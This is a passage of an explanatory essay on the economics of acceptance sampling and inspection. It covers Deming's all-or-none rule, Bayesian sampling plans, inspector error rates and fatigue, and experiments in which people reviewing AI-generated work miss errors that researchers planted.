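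Puntel objected that critics of acceptance sampling seldom admit that control charts also rely on samples, and that Mood's theorem counts against the charts in the same way. It would if people used control charts to judge the parts they hadn't measured. But people use a chart to find out whether the process is still in control, so they can't assume that it is. Barnett saw no difficulty in plotting lot sample results on a control chart for this purpose.

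### Lots that vary more or less than binomial lots

The correlation between sample and remainder depends on how much the number of bad parts varies from lot to lot. For binomial lots, the variance is N·p·(1 − p). With 1,000 parts per lot and a 1% defect rate, the average is 10 bad parts and the standard deviation is about 3.1. The correlation is positive if the actual variance is larger than the binomial variance, so that a bad sample suggests a bad remainder, and negative if it is smaller.

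Lots vary more than binomial lots when the defect rate changes from lot to lot, as in the earlier example where half of the lots were 0.1% bad and half were 10% bad. After a sample of 50 with no bad parts, the buyer should expect about 0.15% of the remainder to be bad, and after a sample with two bad parts, about 9.9%. These figures are on opposite sides of the 2% break-even rate, which is why sampling saved money in that example. In the 1960s, *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, a report from the University of Copenhagen, worked out the cheapest sampling plans for this kind of mixture.

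Lots that vary less are rarer, and in them a worse sample points to a cleaner remainder. Imagine a mould with 100 cavities, one of which always makes a bad part. Every lot of 1,000 then contains exactly 10 bad parts. If a sample of 50 contains none of them, all 10 are in the remainder, which is 1.05% bad. If the sample contains three, only seven are left, and the remainder is 0.74% bad. Barnett noted the same dependence for any single lot whose total number of bad parts is already known. An acceptance plan would therefore have the buyer inspect the cleanest remainders and let the others through.

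### The general theorem

Statisticians already knew that, for items that are simply good or bad and for plans that take one sample from each lot, the cheapest policy is to inspect every item or none. Scott Vander Wiel and Stephen Vardeman (1994) proved that this holds much more generally, provided that the items' characteristics are independent and follow the same probability distribution, and that the total cost is the sum of the costs for individual items, each determined by the same rule.

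At any point in an inspection plan, the results so far don't change the odds that the next part is defective, because the parts are independent. Inspecting or skipping that part also doesn't change the cost of dealing with any other, because the costs simply add up. The average cost of inspecting is therefore the same for every part, and so is the average cost of skipping. Whichever is lower for one part is lower for all of them, so a plan that inspects some parts and skips others must sometimes choose the more expensive option. The average cost of any plan lies on the straight line from earlier, with f now standing for the average share of parts that the plan inspects.

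The argument also holds for a continuous stream of parts that isn't divided into lots. Suppose an inspector checks every part until 50 in a row have been good, then checks one in 10 at random, and returns to checking every part as soon as one turns out bad. If 1% of parts are bad, the inspector checks about 16% of them, and the average cost is 58 cents a part, compared with 50 cents for no inspection. If 4% are bad, the inspector checks 46%, and the average cost is $1.54 a part, compared with $1 for full inspection.

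The items need not be just good or bad either. The inspector might measure the thickness of a steel sheet, with the cost of using the sheet depending on how far it is from the specification. The theorem also holds when inspectors make errors, as long as the errors are independent from one item to the next. An inspector who misses some bad parts reduces the average value of every inspection by the same amount, so the line's slope changes but the line stays straight.

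Vander Wiel and Vardeman also examined the two assumptions and what the result means for practitioners. They gave examples in which the best policy is neither all nor none, some because the costs have a different structure and others because the items are not independent, so that inspecting one gives information about the next. When the assumptions hold and the defect rate is known and steady, either full inspection or no inspection is the cheapest policy, even if the first seems excessive and the second reckless. A quality manager who wants to justify a sampling plan on cost should therefore be able to name the condition that fails in the plant.

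## When does a spot check beat both full inspection and none?

The all-or-none result requires a steady, known defect rate, and the main criticism of Deming's rule is that buyers seldom have one. R. E. Barlow and X. Zhang published "A Critique of Deming's Discussion of Acceptance Sampling Procedures" in 1984 and a Bayesian analysis of the same procedures three years later. A Bayesian analysis starts from what the buyer already believes about the defect rate and revises that belief with each inspection result. Stephen Vardeman, who later proved the general theorem with Vander Wiel, defended a place for inspection in statistical quality control (SQC) in "The Legitimate Role of Inspection in Modern SQC" (1986).

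The criticism is of Deming's assumption that the supply is steady in quality, not of his algebra. When quality differs between lots, a buyer can use samples to decide which lots to inspect.

### Lots of two qualities

Suppose a factory receives lots of 1,000 parts, and k1 is $1 and k2 is $50, as before. Nine lots in ten are good, with 0.5% of their parts defective. One in ten is bad, with 10% defective, perhaps because the supplier used a worn tool. The lots look the same on arrival. The overall defect rate is 1.45%, below the break-even rate of 2%, so a manager who looks only at the average will inspect nothing. The figures below again leave out replacement costs.

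| Policy | Good lot | Bad lot | Average lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect none | $250 | $5,000 | $725 |
| Inspect all | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Check 30, pass the lot on one defect or fewer | $280 | $1,713 | $423 |
| Check 70, pass the lot on two defects or fewer | $306 | $1,090 | $385 |
| Know each lot's quality in advance | $250 | $1,000 | $325 |

When a lot fails the sample, the factory inspects the rest of it. With the sample of 30, about 99% of the good lots pass and 82% of the bad ones fail.

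Before sampling, a lot has a 10% chance of being bad. If a sample of 30 contains no defects, that chance falls to about 0.5%, and the buyer should expect 0.55% of the remaining parts to be defective. After one defect, the chance is about 11% and the expected defect rate is 1.5%, which is still below break-even. After two, the chance is 73% and the expected rate is 7.4%, so inspecting the remaining 970 parts saves money. The cut-off between one defect and two depends on the costs and the mixture of lots.

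Compared with no inspection, full inspection saves $4,000 on a bad lot and wastes $750 on a good one. One lot in ten is bad, so a factory that knew which lots were bad would save an average of $400 a lot. The sample of 30 saves $302 of this. Of the $98 that it misses, about $71 comes from bad lots that pass, $20 from checking 30 parts in good lots, and $7 from good lots that fail by chance. The larger sample does better because it lets far fewer bad lots through, but no single sample of fixed size can bring the cost much below $385.

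The University of Copenhagen report mentioned earlier, *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, covers this kind of mixture. According to the report, a spot check can beat both full inspection and none only if the break-even rate lies between the two defect rates. Otherwise the same treatment is best for every lot, as in Deming's Cases 1 and 2.

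Bad lots must also be common enough to justify a spot check. Compared with no inspection, checking 30 items costs about $30 more on a good lot and saves about $3,290 on a bad one, so it is the better policy if more than about one lot in 112 is bad. Full inspection is cheaper than the spot check only when more than half of the lots are bad. Between those limits the spot check beats both of Deming's policies, so the buyer needs only a rough idea of how often bad lots arrive.

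A badly chosen sample can cost more than no inspection. At this cost ratio, Orsini's rules call for a sample of 200 with no defects allowed, which would cost about $802 a lot because 63% of the good lots would fail.

Small lots gain less from sampling. If the same supply came in lots of 100, the cost per lot would be $72.50 with no inspection and $32.50 with perfect knowledge. Checking 15 parts and allowing no defects would cost about $54, which achieves a little under half of the possible saving, compared with 85% for the best plan on lots of 1,000. The buyer needs nearly as much evidence to classify a small lot as a large one, but has fewer remaining parts to apply the result to.

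### Bayesian sampling plans

Real supplies rarely come in exactly two qualities. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (1978), Anders Hald said that in his experience most records of lot quality fit a model in which the process average varies continuously from lot to lot. The distribution of lot quality before sampling is called the prior distribution. It need not be a person's opinion, though the word "prior" is often used that way, which makes some engineers wary of it. Easterling's *On the Use of Prior Distributions in Acceptance Sampling* names acceptance sampling as a case in which the prior describes real variation from lot to lot. A buyer can estimate it from inspection records.

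A Bayesian sampling plan is the sample size and acceptance number that give the lowest average cost for a given prior and given costs. Guthrie and Johns worked out in 1959 how such plans behave when lots are large and costs are linear, and Hald published a system of plans a year later. If lots come in only two well-separated qualities, the best sample size n grows with the logarithm of the lot size N. If quality varies continuously around the break-even rate, n grows faster, roughly with the square root of N, so a lot four times as large needs a sample about twice as large. It grows faster because some lots lie close to break-even and are hard to classify. Misjudging one of these lots costs little, and the total loss from misjudgement is proportional to N/n. Adding the cost of the sample gives a sum of the form n + a·N/n, where a depends on the costs and the prior. This sum is smallest when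 n = √(aN).

The Japanese economist Yoshiaki Satō gave a complete example in *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution* (1977). Testing an item costs 5 yen, repairing a defective one found in the test costs 10, and accepting a defective one costs 36. The repair cost makes the break-even rate 5/(36 − 10), or 19.2%. The average lot is 11.1% defective, but the lots vary widely, and about 18% of them are worse than break-even. Inspecting nothing costs an average of 4,000 yen a lot and inspecting everything about 6,100. (The article prints a lot size of 100, but its costs fit lots of 1,000.)

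Satō's best plan tests 35 items and accepts the lot if seven or fewer are defective, at an average cost of 3,731 yen. His prior is equivalent to having already tested nine items and found one defective. If x of the 35 items are defective, the expected defective share in the rest of the lot is therefore (1 + x)/44. That share is 18.2% for seven defective items, just under break-even, and 20.5% for eight, just over it.

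Satō also tried plans designed in the ordinary way, without cost figures, from one defect rate that the buyer wants to accept and another that the buyer wants to reject. With rates of 10% and 25%, on either side of the break-even rate, the plan cost only 33 yen more than the best one. With rates of 2% and 12%, both below break-even, the plan tested 41 items and accepted the lot if it found no more than two defects. By his cost model, that plan costs about 4,500 yen a lot, so the buyer would do better to inspect nothing.

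Hald similarly found, in general terms, that a sample half or twice the best size raises the avoidable cost by no more than about 14%, and that choosing the right kind of model matters more than knowing its parameters precisely. Likewise, in the two-quality example, the best plans that allow one, two and three defects use samples of roughly 50, 70 and 85 parts, but differ in cost by less than $10 a lot.

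Few factories adopted these plans. The Copenhagen report listed three reasons: precise information on costs and lot quality is hard to get, the mathematics is difficult and lacked adequate tables, and if the buyer doesn't sample because of the calculation, nothing afterwards checks its assumptions. Brown and Rutemiller observed in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (1974) that neither the Dodge–Romig plans nor Hald's had become widely popular, while the military standard, which ignored costs, dominated in the West.

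Computers removed the mathematical obstacle. Moskowitz and Berry (1976), in *A Bayesian Algorithm for Determining Optimal Single Sample Acceptance Plans*, gave a general method for finding the cheapest plan. Lorenzen (1985), in *Minimum cost sampling plans using bayesian methods*, derived formulas for any costs and any prior on supplier quality, and supplied computer code for items that are simply good or bad. William Guenther showed how to use a computer to find plans under Hald's linear costs, with or without a prior.

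Puntel's complaint about Deming's formula is that companies seldom have the figures for it. The complaint applies even more to the Bayesian plans, which need the whole distribution of lot quality. But these plans tolerate rough estimates, and a buyer who samples collects the missing data along the way.

### Sampling as insurance

A supplier's process may run steadily for months, but Hald said it will sooner or later go out of control and make poorer product until someone notices and corrects it. He called the lots from these periods outliers and left them out of the prior distribution, because past records are a poor guide to how bad those lots will be.

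Hald used this to explain the Dodge–Romig tables, which Deming had criticised for fixing a quality level without regard to cost. If there were no outliers and the process were in control at an acceptable rate, Hald said, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. The tables guarantee that a lot of a specified bad quality will seldom pass, but the producer has to sample every lot and needlessly reject some normal ones. In an example with a continuous prior, Hald compared the tables with the cheapest plans that gave the same protection. With a tolerance of 2% defective, the avoidable cost was at most about 6% higher with the tables than with the cheapest plans for lots of between 500 and 10,000 items, though the tables did worse for very large lots.

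Brown and Rutemiller worked out what a company pays under MIL-STD-105D while its process is steady. Their lots hold 100 items, 4% of them defective. Inspecting an item costs $1.80 in a sample but $1.20 when inspectors check a whole lot, because drawing a random sample takes extra work. Replacing a defective item costs $10 if the inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later. The standard also makes the company stop sampling after too many consecutive lots on tightened inspection, and each stop costs $600. Under these assumptions, the standard's 4% plan costs $1.36 an item and full inspection costs $1.60.

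They recorded a saving from sampling but didn't work out the cost of inspecting nothing, which is $1.20 an item at 4% defective and $30 per defective item. The break-even rate is $1.20/($30 − $10), or 6%. Because 4% is below that, Deming's rule also gives no inspection as the cheapest policy. Sampling costs 16 cents more per item, but it protects against a sudden rise in defects, which they said was its purpose.

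One result in their paper seems to contradict this, but it understates the cost of full inspection. By their figures, the strictest plan they tried costs $1.18 an item, slightly less than no inspection. Under that plan, the company stops sampling after an average of 16 lots and then inspects ten lots in full, which the $600 is meant to cover. Inspecting those 1,000 items at $1.20 each costs $1,200, and replacing the 40 defective ones costs another $400. With $1,600 in place of $600, the plan costs about $1.56 an item.

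Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how often the process goes wrong and how much damage it does before anyone notices, and a calculation that assumes a steady 4% includes neither figure.

### Costs that do not add up item by item

A spot check can beat both full inspection and none even when the defect rate is steady and known, if inspections become more expensive or less useful as more items are checked. Suppose that 4% of parts are defective and each inspection saves an average of $2 before its own cost. The factory's own inspectors can check 400 parts of each 1,000-part lot at $1 each, and further checks require overtime at $3 each. The factory should inspect 400 parts and leave 600, which costs $1,600 per lot, including expected losses from defects. Inspecting everything would cost $2,200, and inspecting nothing would cost $2,000.

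Set-up costs weaken the case for a spot check. If an inspector has to spend $100 on unpacking a lot and calibrating a gauge before the first check, a spot check incurs the whole $100 but catches fewer defects than full inspection. With a steady supply, the choice is still all or nothing, and the break-even rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. When lots vary, sampling can still be worthwhile. In the two-quality example, checking 70 parts would cost $485 per lot with set-up included, well below the $725 for no inspection.

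Harm can also depend on the total number of defects that escape. Suppose a factory ships lots of 100 parts from a steady supply that is 2% defective. The customer tolerates up to two defective parts in a lot but charges a $500 penalty for three or more. Without inspection, 32% of lots incur the penalty, at an average cost of $162 per lot. Full inspection costs $100. If the factory inspects 70 parts and replaces the bad ones, the chance of three or more defects among the other 30 is only about 2%, and the average total cost is $81. Inspecting those 30 as well would cost another $30 and save only about $11 in expected penalties.

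If a single escape does all the damage, partial inspection is a poor compromise. Take lots of 100 parts that are 1% defective, and suppose that one or more escapes trigger a single $150 recall. Inspecting nothing costs an average of $95, and inspecting everything costs $100. Inspecting half the parts costs $50 and leaves a 39% chance of a recall, for an average total of $109. The first 50 inspections provide little protection because the uninspected half may still contain a defect that triggers the recall.

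When a test destroys the part, full inspection is not an option. According to the American Society for Quality's guide *Attribute & Variable Sampling Plans and Inspection Procedures*, the military standards grew out of the need to test munitions without inspecting all of them. The buyer can still accept a lot untested, scrap it untested, or test a sample and then decide. If a part costs $1 and the test itself costs almost nothing, the two-quality example works out as before, with "scrap the rest" in place of "inspect the rest". Testing 30 parts and scrapping the lot if two or more fail costs $423 per lot, compared with $725 for accepting everything and $1,000 for scrapping everything. Mood's result still applies if every lot comes from the same steady process.

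### Sampling to decide and sampling to learn

Deming objected to using a sample to decide what to do with a lot, but he required samples for finding out what a process was doing. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he made the same distinction for statistics in general. An enumerative study estimates how many units in an existing collection belong to some class, for example to settle a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for acting on the process that made the units, to improve what it makes in future. Inspectors who check every part in a warehouse have answered the enumerative question completely, but they still don't know what the supplier will ship next month, because that depends on whether the process stays the same.

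For the enumerative question, Barnett calculated that when the process is in control, inspecting n items from a lot of N reduces the variance of the estimate of the lot's total number of defects by only a fraction n/N. A sample of 50 from a lot of 1,000 therefore reduces it by 5%. For the analytic question, the same 50 results count in full, whether they come from one lot or from 50, as long as the process hasn't changed.

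Deming wanted even a company that inspects nothing to measure routinely, but it needn't measure every lot. Suppose a supplier runs steadily at 0.5% defective and occasionally shifts to 10%, staying there until someone notices. The factory uses the same check of 30 parts with the same limit of one defect, and acts on the supplier as soon as a lot fails. If it checks every lot, it spends about $30 a lot while the supply is good and lets through an average of only 0.2 bad lots after a shift. If it checks one lot in ten, it spends about $3 a lot and lets through nearly seven bad lots, each costing $4,000 more than with full inspection. The lighter schedule is cheaper if shifts occur less often than about once in 1,000 lots. The best schedule therefore depends mainly on how often the process goes wrong, and the buyer has to measure to find that out.

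Deming answered the critics by proposing to remove the variation. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969), he wrote that statistical methods detect the special causes that need correction and show who has to correct them. In the two-quality example, the lots that are 10% defective come from a special cause. A control chart of the samples would show it within a few weeks, and someone at the supplier could trace it to the worn tool. If every lot were 0.5% defective, the factory would inspect nothing and pay $250 a lot. That is $135 less than it pays for the mixed lots under the best sampling plan, and $75 less than it would pay if it knew each mixed lot's quality in advance. At ten lots a day, a $20,000 repair would pay for itself in 15 working days. The factory needs to keep sampling until the repair is made, and the samples also help it find the fault.

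This reply is strong when a buyer has a long relationship with one supplier who makes the same part year after year, as in the factories Deming advised. It is weaker elsewhere. A company that buys through a broker may not know who made the lot, and a one-off purchase has no later lots to improve. Timber and harvested crops vary for reasons that nobody controls. Baudin noted that buyers can't expect mature processes when a new product is being introduced, or in high-technology industries, where a product is obsolete by the time its process matures. Even where repair is possible in principle, it can fail, as it did in several of Papadakis's cases.

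Repair also takes time, and lots keep arriving while it is under way. Deming accepted sampling during that time for a supply in chaos, and the critics would also accept it for any supply in which a buyer can't yet tell good lots from bad. If errors in AI work come in clusters, with some batches much worse than others, sampling would likewise help a reviewer tell good batches from bad.

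## What changes when inspectors miss defects or cannot keep up?

The break-even rate of k1/k2 assumes that inspectors catch every bad item and pass every good one. Real inspectors miss some bad items and reject some good ones, and both mistakes make inspection worth less than the formula implies. Inspectors also get tired and run out of time, and then the cheapest policy may be to inspect only some items.

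### The formula with misses and false alarms

The detection rate, s, is the share of bad items that an inspector recognises as bad. Inspecting an item still costs k1, but it prevents an escape only if the item is bad and the inspector notices. The average saving is therefore p·s·k2 instead of p·k2, and the break-even rate becomes

break-even rate = k1/(s·k2)

Suppose inspecting an item costs $5, an escape costs $100 and 6% of items are bad. Without inspection, escapes cost an average of $6 an item. A perfect inspector prevents that loss for $5, so inspecting everything saves $1 an item. An inspector who catches 70% of the bad items also costs $5 but prevents only $4.20 of the loss, so the company pays $6.80 an item and would do better to inspect nothing. The defect rate at which inspection breaks even has risen from 5% to 7.1%.

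Rejecting good items adds another cost. Let f, the false-alarm rate, be the share of good items that the inspector rejects by mistake, and let k3 be the cost of each false alarm, such as a second examination or the loss of a good part. A share 1 − p of the items is good, so inspection pays if

p·s·k2 > k1 + (1 − p)·f·k3

Solving for p gives a break-even rate of (k1 + f·k3)/(s·k2 + f·k3). The table uses the same costs and 6% defect rate, and leaves out replacements for bad items.

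| Inspector | Cost per item, all inspected | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | $5.00 | 5.0% |
| Catches 70% | $6.80 | 7.1% |
| Catches 70%, rejects 2% of good items at $20 each | $7.18 | 7.7% |
| Catches 30% | $9.20 | 16.7% |

Inspecting nothing costs $6 an item, so only the perfect inspector is worth paying for. A company can easily set k3 too low because accountants don't record damage to morale. In his New Delhi speech, Deming warned that inspectors who classify good product as defective can demoralise the people who made it.

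If s and f are the same for every item, inspection errors change only the switching point. The choice is still all or none, because Vander Wiel and Vardeman's theorem allows for inspectors who err independently.

A manager who takes the defect rate from inspection records has already allowed for the misses. The inspector who catches 70% of bad items records a rate of 4.2%, which is p·s. Comparing 4.2% with the simple break-even rate of 5% gives the right answer, and comparing it with 7.1% would count the misses twice. But the manager can learn little from these records about what customers receive. Even after full inspection, 1.8% of the items they receive are bad. If the recorded rate falls to 3%, the supplier may have improved, or the inspectors may now be catching only half of the bad items.

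To tell these apart, a company has to measure s. It can plant known defects among the items, or have two people inspect the same items without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 40 bad items, the second finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second inspector found 28 of the first one's 40, a detection rate of 70%, and the first found 28 of the second one's 35, or 80%. That suggests there are about 50 bad items, three of which both inspectors missed. If some defects are hard for everyone to see, the true number is higher. Deming's *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) addresses the same problem, including which records a company should keep to improve its inspectors' performance.

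### How much inspectors catch

Industrial engineers have written about inspectors' mistakes since at least 1935, when Joseph Juran published "Inspectors' Errors in Quality Control". H. J. Jacobson's "A Study of Inspector Accuracy" followed in 1952. In a later set of experiments, trained inspectors at one stage of electronic chip production accepted 23% of chips with anomalies and rejected 2% of chips without them. With those error rates and the costs above, the break-even rate would be 7%. The chips went through many stages of inspection, so later stages may have caught some of the missed chips.

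In *The Illusion Of Quality*, Scazzero and Longenecker tested inspectors' judgements of electrical connections at an electronics company and found that the inspectors accepted a high proportion of the connections they should have rejected. Many organisations have no such figures. According to See, in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, nobody had examined how reliable visual inspection of weapons parts was until Sandia National Laboratories ran an experiment for the US nuclear weapons programme.

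The detection rate also depends on how common defects are. Douglas Harris reported in 1968 that inspection accuracy fell as defects became rarer, and researchers have since found the same in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students were told what share of each block of images was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed a smaller percentage but raised more false alarms.

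This is partly sensible, because when 90% of the images are harmless, someone who can't decide about one will usually be right to call it harmless. But this reasoning ignores the cost of an escape. In the example where inspecting an item costs $5 and an escape costs $100, a supply that is 10% bad is at twice the simple break-even rate, and a perfect inspector would save a net $5 an item. An inspector who misses 51.1% of the bad items prevents only $4.89 in losses per item inspected, so inspection doesn't quite pay. The students were not professional inspectors, so that miss rate may not carry over to a factory.

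Adding inspectors doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students at the 10% rate, misses became more frequent because the typical student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it. Rejecting an item if any one inspector objects avoids this but adds false alarms.

Deming warned that a second signature can make both signers careless, as happened with the printer's 11 proofreaders. Two inspectors who each independently catch 70% of the bad items would together catch 91%. If each relaxes to 45% because the other is there, they catch just under 70% together, so the company pays two inspectors to do about as well as one careful inspector.

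Changing what inspectors see can raise s. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous images among those on which people got feedback. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images.

### People checking AI work

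Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 planted errors in AI output and recorded what people did with it. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited and that 75% of them considered the drafts safe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

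Programmers did a little better in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had said covered only basic functionality. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 attempts, a detection rate of 39%. In 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a manager couldn't have used their confidence to decide which work to recheck. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the difference is probably time spent repairing the code.

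People who ask an AI for answers check even less, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call cognitive surrender in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved reasoning problems that tempt people into a wrong first answer, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

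In another of their experiments, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, this raised the share who rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Doubling s halves the break-even rate, so the gain could be worth far more than the bonus. But giving feedback requires already knowing the right answer, and in ordinary work inspectors' employers usually know it only for errors they planted themselves.

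Two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan scored the whole diagnosis instead of counting the AI errors they accepted. In one of them, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in score was probably larger among those who did.

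In the later trial, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), 72 physicians all received flawed advice in half of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The researchers computed the ratings from the judgements of three other AI models. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small.

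Reviewers would have made some of the errors they accept from an AI even without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians questioned simulated patients with or without an AI assistant. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Those who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also made physicians more likely to include the correct diagnosis in their top three. One author works for the company that sells it. The reason a reviewer misses an error doesn't affect a cost calculation, but an employer that blames the AI for every accepted error will overestimate how many it can prevent by training reviewers to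 distrust the AI.

Skill helps, but not enough to make review reliable. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, gave 27 radiologists a suggested rating for each mammogram. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

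Some reviewers resist bad advice much better than others. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper also cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own field, so they could form their own opinion before weighing the AI's.

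Most of these experiments planted errors in a large share of the work, such as half of the six cases in the Pakistani trials and four of the 18 replies to patients. The Spanish physicians' assistant made its own mistakes, but the researchers had picked difficult cases, and its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. If people notice fewer defects when defects are rare, detection could be worse in ordinary work, where an AI's errors may be less common. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested 577 people with an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams, and found that people used it less when they saw more errors. If people also rely more on an AI that rarely makes errors, they may give its few errors little scrutiny. However, detection could also be better in ordinary work, because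 some of the planted errors were designed to be hard to spot and no participant was accountable to a real patient or customer.

If s is between 25% and 40%, the break-even rate is 2.5 to 4 times k1/k2, and a company that reviews everything still lets through 60% to 75% of the errors. This weakens the earlier argument that a manager who knows nothing about the defect rate should lean towards full inspection. If a check costs $1, an escaped error costs $50 and the inspector catches 30% of errors, skipping the check wastes at most $14 an item, compared with $49 if the inspector caught every error. That is still far more than the $1 wasted on a needless check, but the argument fails if a check costs more than half of s·k2.

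### When each inspection affects the others

Fatigue violates the theorem's condition that costs add up item by item, because checking one more item makes the inspector less likely to notice a defect in the others. Suppose a company receives 100 items a day, 10% of them bad, and k1 is $5 and k2 is $100. Its one inspector would catch 90% of the bad items on a very light day, and that rate falls by half a percentage point for each item added to the day's work. For simplicity, the lower rate applies to every item checked that day.

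| Items inspected | Detection rate | Bad items caught | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | $1,000 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.6 | $940 |
| 40 | 70% | 2.8 | $920 |
| 60 | 60% | 3.6 | $940 |
| 80 | 50% | 4.0 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 40% | 4.0 | $1,100 |

The cheapest policy is to inspect 40 of the 100 items, even though the defect rate is steady and known and all the items look alike. Beyond 40, inspecting one more item costs $5 and prevents an average of $7 in losses from escaped defects, a gain of $2. But it also lowers the detection rate on the other 40 items by half a percentage point, and with $10 at risk on each, that costs $2. A manager who checks only whether inspection pays for itself on average would inspect 80 items, which leaves the company no better off than inspecting none. Inspecting the last 20 as well would add $100 in inspection costs and catch no more defects.

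The company can also restore the all-or-none result by adding inspectors. If three inspectors share the 100 items at the same cost per item, each catches about 73% of the bad items in their share, and full inspection costs about $767 a day. Adding inspectors may be impractical, as it was for the company in Deming's example where the best workload was 60 items a day.

The straight-line decline above is only an illustration, and how steeply detection falls in a real workday has to be measured. Some evidence suggests that attention carries over from one item to the next. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern is real, it violates another of the theorem's assumptions,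 that inspectors' errors are independent from item to item.

### When there are not enough hours

A company may also inspect only some items because it lacks the hours to check them all. If the items are alike and each is worth inspecting, the company should inspect as many as it has time for, and it doesn't matter which. Inspecting everything would still be the cheapest policy if the company had the hours, even though the partial inspection may look like a spot check.

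When items differ, the order of review matters. Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour has eight hours for the following work. The loss avoided per item is p·s·k2.

| Work | Items | Time per item | Loss avoided per item | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 10 | 15 minutes | $80 | $320 |
| Invoices | 60 | 6 minutes | $18 | $180 |
| Reports | 40 | 30 minutes | $70 | $140 |

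Reviewing a contract costs $15, an invoice $6 and a report $30. At these costs everything is worth reviewing, but that would take 28.5 hours and the reviewer has eight. The reviewer avoids the most losses by starting with the work that avoids the largest loss per hour. That means reviewing all ten contracts and then 55 invoices, which avoids $1,790 in losses. Starting with the work that avoids the largest loss per item would mean reviewing the contracts and then 11 reports, which avoids $1,570. If the reports contain the most errors, at 20%, and the reviewer starts with them for that reason, there is time for only 16 reports, and the review avoids $1,120.

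When time is scarce, the effective k1 (the cost of inspecting one item) rises. Half an hour spent reviewing a report could have avoided $90 in losses if spent on invoices. The effective cost of the review is therefore $90, not $30, and since the review would avoid only $70 in losses, the reviewer should skip it. In general, the effective k1 is the time an item takes multiplied by the loss avoided per hour on the least valuable work that still fits into the day. As the queue of valuable work grows, the effective k1 rises, and some items are no longer worth reviewing even though their defect rate and escape cost haven't changed.

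A second reviewer working eight hours at $60 an hour could finish the invoices and review 15 reports. By the same figure, that would avoid a further $1,140 for $480 in wages, so the company should hire one if it can find someone competent.

Reviewers who are short of time can also spend less of it on each item. In the chip experiments, a sixfold difference in inspection speed changed accuracy by less than a factor of two. An inspector who works six times as fast and catches at least half as large a share of the defects finds at least three times as many per hour, if there are enough chips to fill the time. When extra checks on an item bring diminishing returns, it is better to inspect many items lightly than a few thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this pattern with an AI reviewer that caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up per draft, 48% with three and 100% with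 nine. One look-up on each of nine flawed drafts would catch about 2.9 errors, while nine on a single draft would catch one. The advantage shrinks if the reviewer needs a long time to understand each draft before the first look-up.

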